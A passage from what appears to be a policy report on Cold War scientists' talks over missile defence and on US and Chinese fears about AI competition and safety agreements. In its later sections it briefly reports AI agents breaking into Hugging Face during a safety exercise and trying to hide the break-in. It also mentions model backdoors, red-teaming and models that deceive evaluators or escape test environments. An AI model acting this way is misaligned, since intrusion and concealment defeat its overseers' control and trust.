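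Both delegations had connections to their governments. National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* lists Jerome Wiesner, who had been Kennedy's science adviser, and other current or former members of the president's scientific advisory committee. In January that year, Wiesner had attended a discussion of ABMs with Johnson, McNamara and the military chiefs, according to the White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967). Henry Kissinger, who was Nixon's national security adviser two years later, also took part on the American side. The Soviet delegation included Millionshchikov; Lev Artsimovich, who headed the Soviet fusion programme; and Georgy Arbatov, who later advised Gorbachev.

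Before leaving, the Americans met officials from the State Department and the arms control agency. According to *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), the prevailing view was that bringing the Soviets into official talks would be the most useful result. The United States had by then announced its own ABM deployment, and the Americans had seen no Soviet reaction to it.

The Americans sent a memorandum ahead of the meeting, which appears with a letter from Doty (1967) to Millionshchikov. They wrote that they were concerned that political and technical developments were driving both countries into "a new round in the strategic arms race". This expressed a fear without accusing either country. Kosygin had understood McNamara's talk of cheap offensive weapons as a defence of American missiles. The memorandum's writers instead described the race itself as the danger, which Soviet scientists could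 discuss without conceding that their country was to blame.

The public did not hear the talks, but they were not completely private. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025), the physicist Richard Garwin recalls that the Soviet members sometimes left the Americans alone in a meeting room in Moscow. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who joined the talks later, assured the Americans that no word would be missed, which they took to mean that someone was recording. Kelman would not have allowed this, but being recorded had some advantage for scientists who hoped to influence the Soviet government.

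Surveillance put more pressure on the Soviet participants. Rotblat remembered a KGB officer who arrived late at a Pugwash meeting in 1973 and made Vasily Emelyanov, a former head of the Soviet atomic energy committee, withdraw his name from a statement he had already signed. Others were bolder, such as Artsimovich, who argued openly against official views. Rotblat suspected that Moscow allowed this because it wanted a real debate with the West and knew Western scientists would not talk seriously to party hacks.

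Soviet participants also disagreed with each other in front of foreigners. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on ABMs, and a military member of the same delegation argued against them. The Americans could see that Soviet opinion was less settled than it appeared in official speeches.

### What produced the ABM Treaty?

In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that banned nationwide missile defence. It allowed each country two ABM sites, and a later amendment reduced this to one, with no more than 100 interceptors. Soviet policy had changed in the five years since Kosygin called the idea of limiting missile defence astounding. How much did the scientists contribute to that change?

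Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) traces the treaty to an American "epistemic community", meaning a network of experts with recognised knowledge of a subject, shared beliefs about cause and effect, and a common policy aim. These experts developed the theory of arms control in the United States. The American government then chose their ideas as the basis for its negotiations, through which they spread to the Soviet Union and into the treaty. Adler stresses that this community was national and had several factions. His account does not depend on Pugwash alone, because American negotiators could carry the same ideas to Moscow.

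People closer to the meetings give the scientists more credit. Von Hippel writes that Artsimovich and Millionshchikov helped persuade their government. Rotblat said that Pugwash usually had to wait years to see any effect of its debates, but that this time he could watch it happen. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who has studied the Soviet side most closely, also thinks the scientists mattered, because they had access to the leadership while it was deciding and he does not find the leadership's other motives strong enough to explain the decision.

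Very little evidence survives of what the scientists told Soviet leaders, which is the main weakness in this case. Some of the scientists changed their minds and had chances to say so to people in power, but we do not know whether their advice was decisive. Soviet officials later used the American language of strategic stability, but they may have done so because it made negotiation easier.

Soviet leaders also had reasons to limit ABMs that did not depend on a change of theory. They wanted an agreement with the United States, missile defence was expensive, and their own programme had disappointed them. If they had decided that no system could stop an American attack, they would have given up very little by accepting a ban. But if they still hoped that defence would work, they needed a strong reason to abandon it, and the scientists' warning about the arms race could have been that reason.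 It is unclear from the surviving evidence how optimistic they were.

Kosygin's remarks in London in February 1967 make it harder to believe that the argument alone changed Soviet policy, because he already understood the logic and the cost before the scientists met in Moscow. He may have learned this from Millionshchikov's reports or from American officials. By 1972, however, Soviet missile forces had grown a great deal, and the United States had accepted limits on offensive weapons as well as ABMs, which addressed the concern he had raised.

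The scientists probably helped by making a strange idea familiar and giving it respected supporters inside the Soviet Union. When leaders found other reasons to want a deal, they did not have to learn the argument from their opponents in the negotiations. This claim is more modest than Rotblat's and close to Rouhana's about the Israeli-Palestinian workshops.

The treaty did less to slow the arms race than its supporters had hoped. Neither government was about to build a shield against a full attack, and the Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing quickly after 1972. But the treaty was part of the two countries' first bilateral arms control agreement, and both now said officially that a shield could be dangerous.

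### "Have you changed your minds?"

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, was to develop weapons, such as orbiting lasers, that could destroy missiles in flight.

Each side already feared a first strike by the other. In *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*, von Hippel (2017) writes that an American advocacy group, the Committee on the Present Danger, had convinced Reagan that the country was in mortal danger of a Soviet first strike. Many of its members joined his administration and responded to what they saw as this danger by proposing almost 10,000 new warheads that could threaten Soviet missiles in their silos. To Soviet leaders, SDI then looked like the missing part of a first-strike plan in which the Americans would destroy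 most Soviet missiles on the ground and use the shield against the rest.

*Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013) describes an open letter to American scientists from the Committee of Soviet Scientists, a group from the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The committee recalled that American physicists had persuaded senior Soviet physicists in the 1960s that missile defence was futile and would feed the arms race, and asked whether the Americans had changed their minds.

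Only the Federation of American Scientists, which von Hippel then chaired, answered directly. Von Hippel recalls that its director, Jeremy Stone, had argued for the ABM Treaty on five trips to Moscow in the late 1960s. Stone replied that the federation had not changed its view. That November, he, von Hippel and others travelled to Moscow.

The Soviet scientists asked instead of guessing, which Eyal and her colleagues found improves accuracy. But they also had a political purpose. Velikhov, who led the committee, told von Hippel that he wanted to reopen the old dialogue with the roles reversed, so that Soviet scientists would now try to persuade Washington, through American scientists, that missile defence was a mistake. He also wanted to educate a new generation of Soviet scientists, including himself, about arms control.

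The question could be both tactical and sincere. Von Hippel later recalled that Reagan's speech had raised real doubts about whether defence might become possible after all, and that it took discussion in both countries to dispel them. Garwin explained to the Soviet scientists that the American designs were weak because laser stations in orbit would be huge and easy to attack, and sensors would have difficulty telling warheads from light decoys in space.

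Velikhov, an expert on powerful lasers, led a critical review of similar Soviet proposals in 1983. The next year, Roald Sagdeev, director of the Soviet Space Research Institute, and the military analyst Andrei Kokoshin led a group that recommended an "asymmetric response". The group argued that the Soviet Union should rely on countermeasures instead of building its own shield, because they would work better and cost much less.

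The scientists' technical judgement led fairly directly to a change in Soviet policy. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, took advice from Velikhov and Sagdeev. That September he told *Time* magazine that missile defence was "sheer fantasy", but also dangerous because it could speed up the arms race "in all areas". Over the next two years the Soviet Union closed most of its own programmes of this kind. Saving money was an obvious motive too, but the scientists had given Gorbachev reason to think the cuts were safe.

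Velikhov's group had much less success with its original aim. Von Hippel calls its direct effect on the American debate "negligible". He thinks it had an indirect effect, because supporters of SDI had argued that the Soviet Union would deploy defences in space first if the United States held back. A Soviet decision not to compete weakened this argument.

The decision could reassure only those Americans who believed it, and the Pentagon didn't believe it. In 1985 the Pentagon published drawings of a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia and of what it described as a laser defence site at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. Velikhov arranged for Americans to see both places. A group that included members of Congress visited the radar in 1987, and von Hippel joined an inspection of the Sary Shagan site in 1989.

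The Americans had been right about the radar but wrong about the lasers at Sary Shagan. The radar violated the ABM Treaty because it stood in the middle of the country, and the treaty required such radars to be on the edge, facing outwards. The visitors did not think it could direct a missile defence, but in 1988 the Soviet government offered to dismantle it. At Sary Shagan the inspectors found a 20-kilowatt carbon dioxide laser and some much weaker ruby lasers, while the United States was testing a laser in the megawatt range. An American weapons expert exclaimed "Toys!" when he saw the photographs, which convinced him more quickly than any Soviet assurance could have.

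### Sakharov's argument in 1987

By 1986 Gorbachev had heard that he could defeat a shield cheaply, but he kept a negotiating position based on the older Soviet estimate of the technology and would not cut missiles unless Reagan agreed to limit SDI. At Reykjavik in October the two leaders agreed on the goal of nuclear disarmament but not on a first round of cuts, because Gorbachev wanted the United States to stay within the ABM Treaty for ten years and Reagan refused.

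Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and by then the country's best-known dissident, returned to Moscow that December after seven years of internal exile. On 11 February 1987 Stone and von Hippel visited him in his flat. Stone suggested that Sakharov urge Gorbachev to ignore SDI and accept the arms cuts. Stone predicted that later presidents would drop the programme as unaffordable, and that the United States would not break the ABM Treaty while cuts were under way. Sakharov said he had been thinking much the same.

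The KGB recorded this conversation and sent Gorbachev a partial transcript. Someone, perhaps Gorbachev himself, underlined passages in it. Von Hippel mentions that these included his own remarks about the explosive power and weight of Soviet warheads, and Sakharov's comment about how heavily the Soviet Union relied on missiles in silos. Whoever underlined them seems to have been interested in technical facts about the nuclear balance.

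Three days later an international scientists' forum opened in Moscow, where Sakharov argued publicly that SDI would never have much military value and would fail on its own, so the Soviet Union should stop tying arms cuts to it. Some Soviet strategists there criticised him heavily. Von Hippel then presented the recommendation in a speech at the Kremlin, with Gorbachev in the audience.

On 26 February the Politburo, the Communist Party's executive committee, decided to negotiate on medium-range missiles in Europe separately from the other issues. The decision was narrower than Sakharov's proposal, which covered nuclear cuts in general. In December Gorbachev and Reagan signed a treaty that eliminated more than 2,600 missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and they agreed on the outlines of a later treaty to cut long-range weapons by about half.

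In his book *Perestroika*, Gorbachev wrote that the forum had made a great impression on him and that he had discussed its results with the Politburo before the decision. This is better evidence of influence than anything that survives from the 1960s, but Gorbachev had reason to flatter an audience of foreign intellectuals. His close adviser Alexander Yakovlev had also urged the same step in a memo the day before the Politburo met, mainly because of its likely effect on European and American public opinion. Velikhov's group had already convinced Gorbachev that countermeasures would cost about a tenth of what the Americans spent.

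Events in Washington also made the programme look less threatening. Members of Congress had grown sceptical of SDI, partly because of criticism from Garwin and other American scientists. They limited the programme to research and development and resisted the administration's attempt to reinterpret the ABM Treaty to allow tests in space. Congress was therefore already doing part of what Gorbachev's demand was meant to achieve when he gave it up. Sakharov needed to persuade him only that a shield was unlikely to work and that waiting for a promise about it was preventing an agreement, not that the Americans had good intentions.

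Sakharov and Stone were right about the lasers in orbit, which the United States never deployed, but less accurate about missile defence as a whole. Spending on it continued at about $5 billion a year after Reagan left office. In 1998 a commission chaired by Donald Rumsfeld warned that Iran and North Korea could have intercontinental missiles within five years. In 2002 President George W. Bush, whose defence secretary was Rumsfeld, took the United States out of the ABM Treaty. By 2017 the United States had 30 land-based interceptors in Alaska and California, and von Hippel thought the old link between missile defence and arms cuts was again holding up disarmament.

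## What do Americans fear from China's AI and from an agreement on AI safety?

In public, American officials worry mostly that China will overtake the United States in AI, and some suspect that Beijing would use a safety agreement to catch up. Safety researchers and the heads of AI laboratories talk more about losing control of AI, which is a reason to want an agreement. Some people have both fears.

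Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, manages relations with China on AI. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said on 8 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. The newspaper thought he was addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes, which would give him a reason to stress the danger. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that on the same day he told an audience in Dallas that Chinese firms copy American models and "can never get ahead of us".

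Bessent could believe both, since people often fear an outcome they think unlikely. The fear also affects when he is willing to talk. In May he said that Washington could discuss AI with Beijing because the United States was ahead (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*).

### Cheating

An agreement does little for a government that cannot tell whether its rival is keeping it. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to hack to steal trade secrets for their own companies. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, calls that pledge short-lived and unenforceable. Proving a breach meant proving what a government had known and intended, and neither side trusted the other to judge intent. Kimmel adds that Beijing's critics complain of slow and inadequate enforcement of its trade commitments.

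AI models are hard to inspect too. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, warns that Chinese models may contain backdoors, or hidden ways in for an attacker, and that "auditing produces limited assurances" (Semafor, *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*). Cotton was writing about models that anyone can download. Inspectors would have even more trouble confirming that a secret model obeys a treaty.

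People with this fear tend to reject any deal they cannot check. The 2015 pledge supports their view of deals that China would gain by breaking. It is weaker evidence about a rule against releasing systems that their own makers cannot control. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that the Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and that a rogue AI could threaten its rule by causing chaos across the country. If so, Beijing would have its own reason to obey such a rule. It would have much less reason to obey one that slowed its best laboratories, because each side could gain by racing while the other waited, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

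Some supporters of an agreement propose verification. According to Kimmel, a scenario called Plan A has the two countries declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. Training the most advanced models takes many chips, so an honest declaration would show roughly what each country could build, but inspectors would still have to look for undeclared chips. Kimmel doubts that Beijing would cooperate, since it may see such a plan as a disguised attempt to contain China.

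American officials do not always insist on being able to check compliance. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said in November 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither army can easily observe how the other makes such decisions, but a government that already plans to keep humans involved gives up little by promising to do so.

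### A limit that binds only Americans

China could also keep every promise it made and still leave its laboratories freer than American ones. Bessent says the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

Chinese law gives this fear some support. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that China's binding rules apply to companies offering AI services to the public in mainland China. Regulators can inspect those companies' training data and algorithms. A separate government framework lists more extreme dangers, including models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or escape from test environments, but it is only guidance. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed giving outside evaluators a continuing role inside a laboratory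 while it trains a model. Neither Chinese rules nor American law currently provides for this. If only the United States adopted his proposal, American laboratories would have a duty that Chinese ones lack.

American firms would also find it harder than Chinese ones to break a limit secretly. The Center for American Progress notes that state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over an attack by its AI agents. Few outsiders could expose a Chinese laboratory in the same way.

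However, Washington has already created one-sided limits without any agreement. According to the same report, the administration used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of another model. It exempted Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, partly because American technology companies objected to restricting them. An agreement that restricted both countries' models would make the limits less one-sided.

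*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), by a law professor at Peking University, disputes the reasoning behind the fear. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and Abiri argues that it makes no sense to give up safety rules to extend a lead that disappears so quickly. This argument works best against people who think a lead will last. An official could draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers, because a country that is only slightly ahead could lose its lead during even a short pause.

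### A hidden programme

Some Americans suspect that China has a secret program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. American laboratories are racing towards AGI, while Chinese officials say their country concentrates on applying AI in industries such as manufacturing and robotics. "Is that a fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere?" asked Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, when he described this suspicion in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* in May 2026.

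Sheehan was describing other people's suspicion, and he gave reasons to doubt it. He said Americans in the field are so sure AGI will transform the world that they cannot believe China isn't pursuing it. They are trying to take China's perspective without information, and as in the experiments, people fill the gap with what they already think. As another reason for doubt, he noted that investors valued OpenAI at nearly $800 billion, while leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies were worth about $20 billion.

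Two former Biden officials quoted in the article disagree about China's aims. Jake Sullivan, who was national security adviser, thinks the Chinese really are less convinced about AGI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department, doubts their claims of disinterest. He thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power, an explanation that does not require a secret programme. Heads of Chinese laboratories have complained openly about the shortage, and a hidden programme would have to compete with them for scarce chips.

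The suspicion still supports the position that the United States must keep racing whatever Beijing says. It is also very hard to disprove, because a lack of evidence could mean that the programme is well hidden. A simple denial from a Chinese participant would persuade few people. Information about where China's chips and electricity go would be more persuasive, but a government may not want to share it.

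### "Chips for safety" and stalling

Some Americans fear a "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would relax its export controls on advanced AI chips and China would promise stronger safety measures. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, says Washington should reject such a deal, as it did in 2024, when the Chinese side came to talks in Geneva hoping to get the controls lifted. Singer supports talks with China on AI, so people who favor dialogue can also hold this fear. Others treat the controls as too valuable to trade. David Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told a Senate committee that they preserve American technological, economic and military advantages. China could also abandon its safety promise after receiving chips that the United States could not take back.

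Remler worries about a broader version of the same tactic, in which Beijing says it is behind and asks for concessions to compensate. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* compares this with China's entry into the World Trade Organization and with the Obama-era cyber talks, both of which produced agreements that Washington now thinks disadvantaged American companies. Even at Anthropic, which has championed diplomacy, some people fear that Beijing could use talks to entangle American industry just as it nears a breakthrough.

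The September 2026 summit in Washington is evidence against the fear. Chip controls hardly came up, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, found this strange, because Xi had raised them regularly with Joe Biden. Chan thinks Beijing has grown more confident in its own chips. Forecasters expect domestic suppliers to take nearly 80 percent of China's AI server market in 2026. But the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the US had taken national security controls "off the table", so Beijing may have kept quiet because it saw no chance of success.

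In November, shortly before the next summit, the US government announced further limits on chip sales to China. Safety talks had evidently not softened its policy. Reports in May that it had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to several Chinese firms suggest that commercial lobbying may be more likely than safety talks to loosen the controls.

Kimmel describes a related complaint from a "vocal camp" of sceptics, who say that Beijing gives up very little in direct talks and draws them out to preserve the status quo. In AI, delay helps China only if the United States holds something back during the talks, such as a new chip control, because American laboratories otherwise keep working. Kimmel adds that both governments may like talks without results because talking makes them look responsible. He proposes leaving export controls to the economic negotiations and beginning with a working group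 on one or two safety topics.

### Terms that mean different things

In July 2026 Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". Americans who worry about loss of control might welcome this, but Kimmel warns that Beijing can use such words to mean protecting its own technology industry and its national security against foreign threats. If the two governments signed a commitment to controllable AI, the United States could be thinking of runaway agents and China of dependence on foreign software, and each could then accuse the other of breaking the commitment.

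Chinese state television has asked Washington to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from technological competition. An American who fears "chips for safety" may hear this as an attempt to get rid of export controls by classifying them as competition. The Center for American Progress would accept the distinction as a starting point and have the two sides agree on a narrow definition.

Americans also choose words to suit themselves. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the two governments described their new dialogue differently. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and said the leaders had agreed on it, while the Chinese foreign ministry wrote "AI". An investor asked what counts as an "incident" for the planned hotline, and whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify.

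Specific cases are harder to misread than general terms. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chan gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, and the consultant Paul Triolo gives the example of an AI agent that breaks into websites in the other country. Before arguing over a definition, negotiators could ask each side whether it would report such a case.

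### Leakage and distillation

Some Americans expect Chinese experts to use technical exchanges to learn how to build better models. They point to distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation published by NDTV, describes a 2024 example in which researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model, used another OpenAI model to translate them, and trained a Chinese model on the resulting 10,750 examples.

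Distillation is common and not illegal in itself. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of using it illicitly, and OpenAI made similar charges, according to Michigan Public (2026). On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of the same practice. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the alleged methods, including fraudulent accounts and resellers that hide users' identities. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, but said only that it took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered it.

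*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use. Chinese officials had been more flexible in private. When American officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July, the Chinese defended the practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no firm commitments, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters.

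Reuters reports that copying a leading model through distillation cannot reproduce everything the model can do or remove the need for computing power. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, also concedes that copies fall short of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). But his office says copying also strips out safeguards, so a weaker model could still be more dangerous.

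This charge is poor evidence that safety talks would leak information. Distillation requires only customer access to a model, so cancelling a dialogue would not stop it. But the charge does give Americans a reason to expect that Chinese companies would use anything they learned.

Singer proposes limiting what each side shares. Experts could compare how they organise "red teams", the testers who try to make a model misbehave, but should not reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or any specialist biological knowledge. Governments would consult AI companies about what can be shared. The Center for American Progress would go further and have both countries publish their research on keeping AI under control. It thinks the United States might benefit even if China published nothing, because Chinese models would become safer. This works only if safety research can be separated from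 research that makes models more capable.

### When the fears conflict

Loss of control became easier to imagine in July 2026, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

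Anthropic therefore fears both its own technology and Chinese copying. It wants the industry to slow down together, but only through a mechanism that is "verifiable", which answers the fear of cheating. The trouble is that measures against one fear often feed another:

| Measure | Fear it eases | Fear it worsens |
|---|---|---|
| American laboratories slow down alone | Loss of control | Falling behind |
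| Each country inspects the other's laboratories | Cheating, a hidden programme | Leakage |
| Washington sells China fewer chips | Falling behind | Copying, since firms short of computing power gain more from it |
| The two governments promise only what they would do anyway | Cheating | Loss of control, since nobody slows down |

Yusuf Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told Congress that China's shortages of capital, talent and semiconductors force it to compete "through illegitimate means". If he is right, the chip controls that many security analysts favour increase the copying of AI models that those analysts complain about. They may still think the controls worthwhile, because a copied model is weaker than one that China could train with unlimited chips.

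Officials who talk about AI safety often mean something narrower than loss of control. Bessent said in May that he wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Washington and Beijing can cooperate on that without slowing their own laboratories. By November he also hoped to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That month, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements" but that he opposed any "globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

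### What each group thinks is feasible

Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had negotiated with China, and six people involved in AI safety or Track II talks, to rate twelve topics for an official dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable. The former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly everything. Kimmel recruited most of the respondents through his own contacts, so the poll is weak evidence of what either profession as a whole thinks. Former negotiators may have learned caution from failed talks. Track II participants may be more optimistic because the Chinese experts they meet have no authority to refuse their requests.

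The topics with the best combined scores were AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and nuclear risk. Loss of control, which safety researchers worry about most, was not among them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

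The Center for American Progress still wants loss of control on the agenda. It suggests American officials begin with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and let the Chinese ask questions. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, also thinks honestly showing China what Americans have observed could influence it a lot. Under Singer's limits, the briefing could cover what the agents did and how OpenAI stopped them, but leave out anything that would help someone repeat the attack.

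## What do Chinese experts and officials fear from American AI policy and safety proposals?

Chinese officials complain most often that the United States uses export controls to hold back China's technology, and some Chinese experts suspect that American safety proposals have the same purpose. Officials also warn about losing control of AI. President Xi Jinping did so in July and November 2026, and a government framework published in September 2026 describes the danger in some detail.

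### Chip controls and containment

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. But Chinese companies could still rent time on such chips in other countries, including Malaysia, as Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) sets out its main terms:

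- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies from China, or from certain other countries, more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide.
- They also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Washington sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.
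- Data centres that already serve the restricted customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- The licence requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

Beijing replied the next day. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce said in *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (2026) that the rule went against what the two presidents had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

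These replies state a position but do not prove that anyone in Beijing is afraid, because a government that only expected its companies to lose money would complain in much the same way.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published two months earlier, is better evidence. It is guidance from China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, and its list of AI safety risks includes poisoned training data, unreliable safeguards and faulty chips. In the same list, the committee warns that "individual countries" are using technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software, tools and services. The committee does not name the United States, but few readers would think it meant another country.

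A Chinese participant who answers a question about AI safety by talking about chips may still be addressing the question, because he fears that Washington could cut China off from what it needs to develop AI. The positions that go with this fear are that Washington should lift its export controls and that China should make its own chips.

Not all Chinese experts see a master plan behind the controls. Chen Hong, a professor in Shanghai, thinks the November rule was rushed out because of domestic political pressure and power struggles between American departments, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) similarly describes a Commerce Department rushing to look tough after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. Lieberthal and Wang found that each country usually sees too much coordination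 in the other's actions. Chen avoids that mistake but still calls the overall policy "technological containment". An American who explains the infighting in Washington may therefore correct a misunderstanding without easing the fear, since Chinese companies lose access to the chips either way.

### Safety rules that could keep China in second place

Because the United States treats China as a rival and keeps tightening chip controls, many Chinese policy analysts doubt that it really wants to cooperate on safety. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written in May 2026 by a participant in Track II talks, reports that these analysts suspect a plan to constrain China's rise. Some believe Washington has historically proposed negotiations and guardrails when its technological lead was small, and relied on pressure when its lead was overwhelming. This theory is hard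 to test because its supporters can count both offers of talks and new sanctions as evidence.

The suspicion does have some basis. If American laboratories had to submit their models for review before release, Chinese laboratories could catch up during the delay. Washington would then have a competitive reason, besides any safety concern, to want similar reviews in China. An equal limit on both countries could also preserve the American lead by holding both at their current levels. Soviet leaders faced a similar problem in 1967, when a ban covering only missile defences would have left the United States with the larger missile force.

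Some Chinese experts worry that joint testing of AI models would let American intelligence collect information about Chinese companies and perhaps the Chinese government. This fear leads to resistance to inspection, because inspectors would need a model's training data, code and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) to examine it thoroughly. Inspectors who could only question the model would learn fewer secrets but could verify much less.

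Many Chinese observers also doubt that an American promise would last, because Congress or a later president could abandon an agreement after China had made real concessions. Some analysts fear that American politicians would then use the same agreement to accuse China of hiding something or breaking the rules.

Chinese officials also object to rules that others write without them. In 2024 the United States held a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech given in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi (2026) called for global rules based on consensus and an important role for the United Nations. He also celebrated the founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that China had proposed. The state newspaper China Daily later likened an American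 proposal for a joint slowdown by AI companies to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

Fear of exclusion is only one reason for this position. Beijing also presents itself as a voice for developing countries, and a private bargain with Washington would make that harder. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that Beijing had not published clear objectives for the renewed dialogue, so the United States was shaping many of the proposed topics.

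### Falling behind militarily

Chinese military writers have worried about an American lead in AI for years. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study from Lancaster University, examines 140 Chinese articles published between 1988 and 2022. The researchers searched China's largest academic database for titles containing the words for both "intelligent" and "military". Most of the writers worked for Chinese military institutes, universities and companies. Ninety of the articles mentioned the United States, and together the 140 named it more often than all other countries combined.

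The first article, from 1988, described American software for military decisions and urged China to have "some sense of urgency". Few others took up the subject until 2015. Interest then grew quickly, particularly after two American developments. In late 2014 Chuck Hagel, the US defence secretary, announced the "Third Offset" strategy, which many Chinese strategists understood as a plan to use AI to stay ahead of China and Russia. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go.

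Hu Xiaofeng, of China's National Defence University, wrote that year that he found this lead more worrying than earlier ones. An army that lacked modern vehicles could close the gap by buying equipment, he argued, but one that fell behind in AI might never recover, "because war may not give you time to catch up".

The resulting position was that China must catch up, with more help from the state. Wang Li, who worked for a Chinese defence electronics company, warned in 2017 that a backward country ends up under the control of others. Chinese strategists admired the United States as well as fearing it, and they copied much of what they admired. The government published a national AI plan, also in 2017, and some foreign analysts noticed that it closely resembled the American plans of 2016.

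The articles were all public, so they do not reveal secret assessments or establish the army's official view. People who choose to write about military AI also tend to believe in it. Only a few expressed caution, such as Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who thought hasty adoption of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Defence engineers also had reason to emphasise the gap, since it helped them ask for funding. Because the study ends in 2022, it does not cover whether the recent success of Chinese models has made strategists less anxious.

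### Why the American explanation fails to reassure

American officials have long defended chip controls as a way to keep advanced computing out of Chinese military programmes. The Commerce Department gave a broader purpose for the November rule, saying it wanted to promote legitimate commercial use of American technology while preventing uses that threaten national security, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*.

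Chinese military writing gives this argument some support. The most cited of the 140 articles concluded that AlphaGo could transform military decision-making. If Chinese officers saw military uses for a program that plays a board game, Americans have reason to expect them to find uses for much more capable models.

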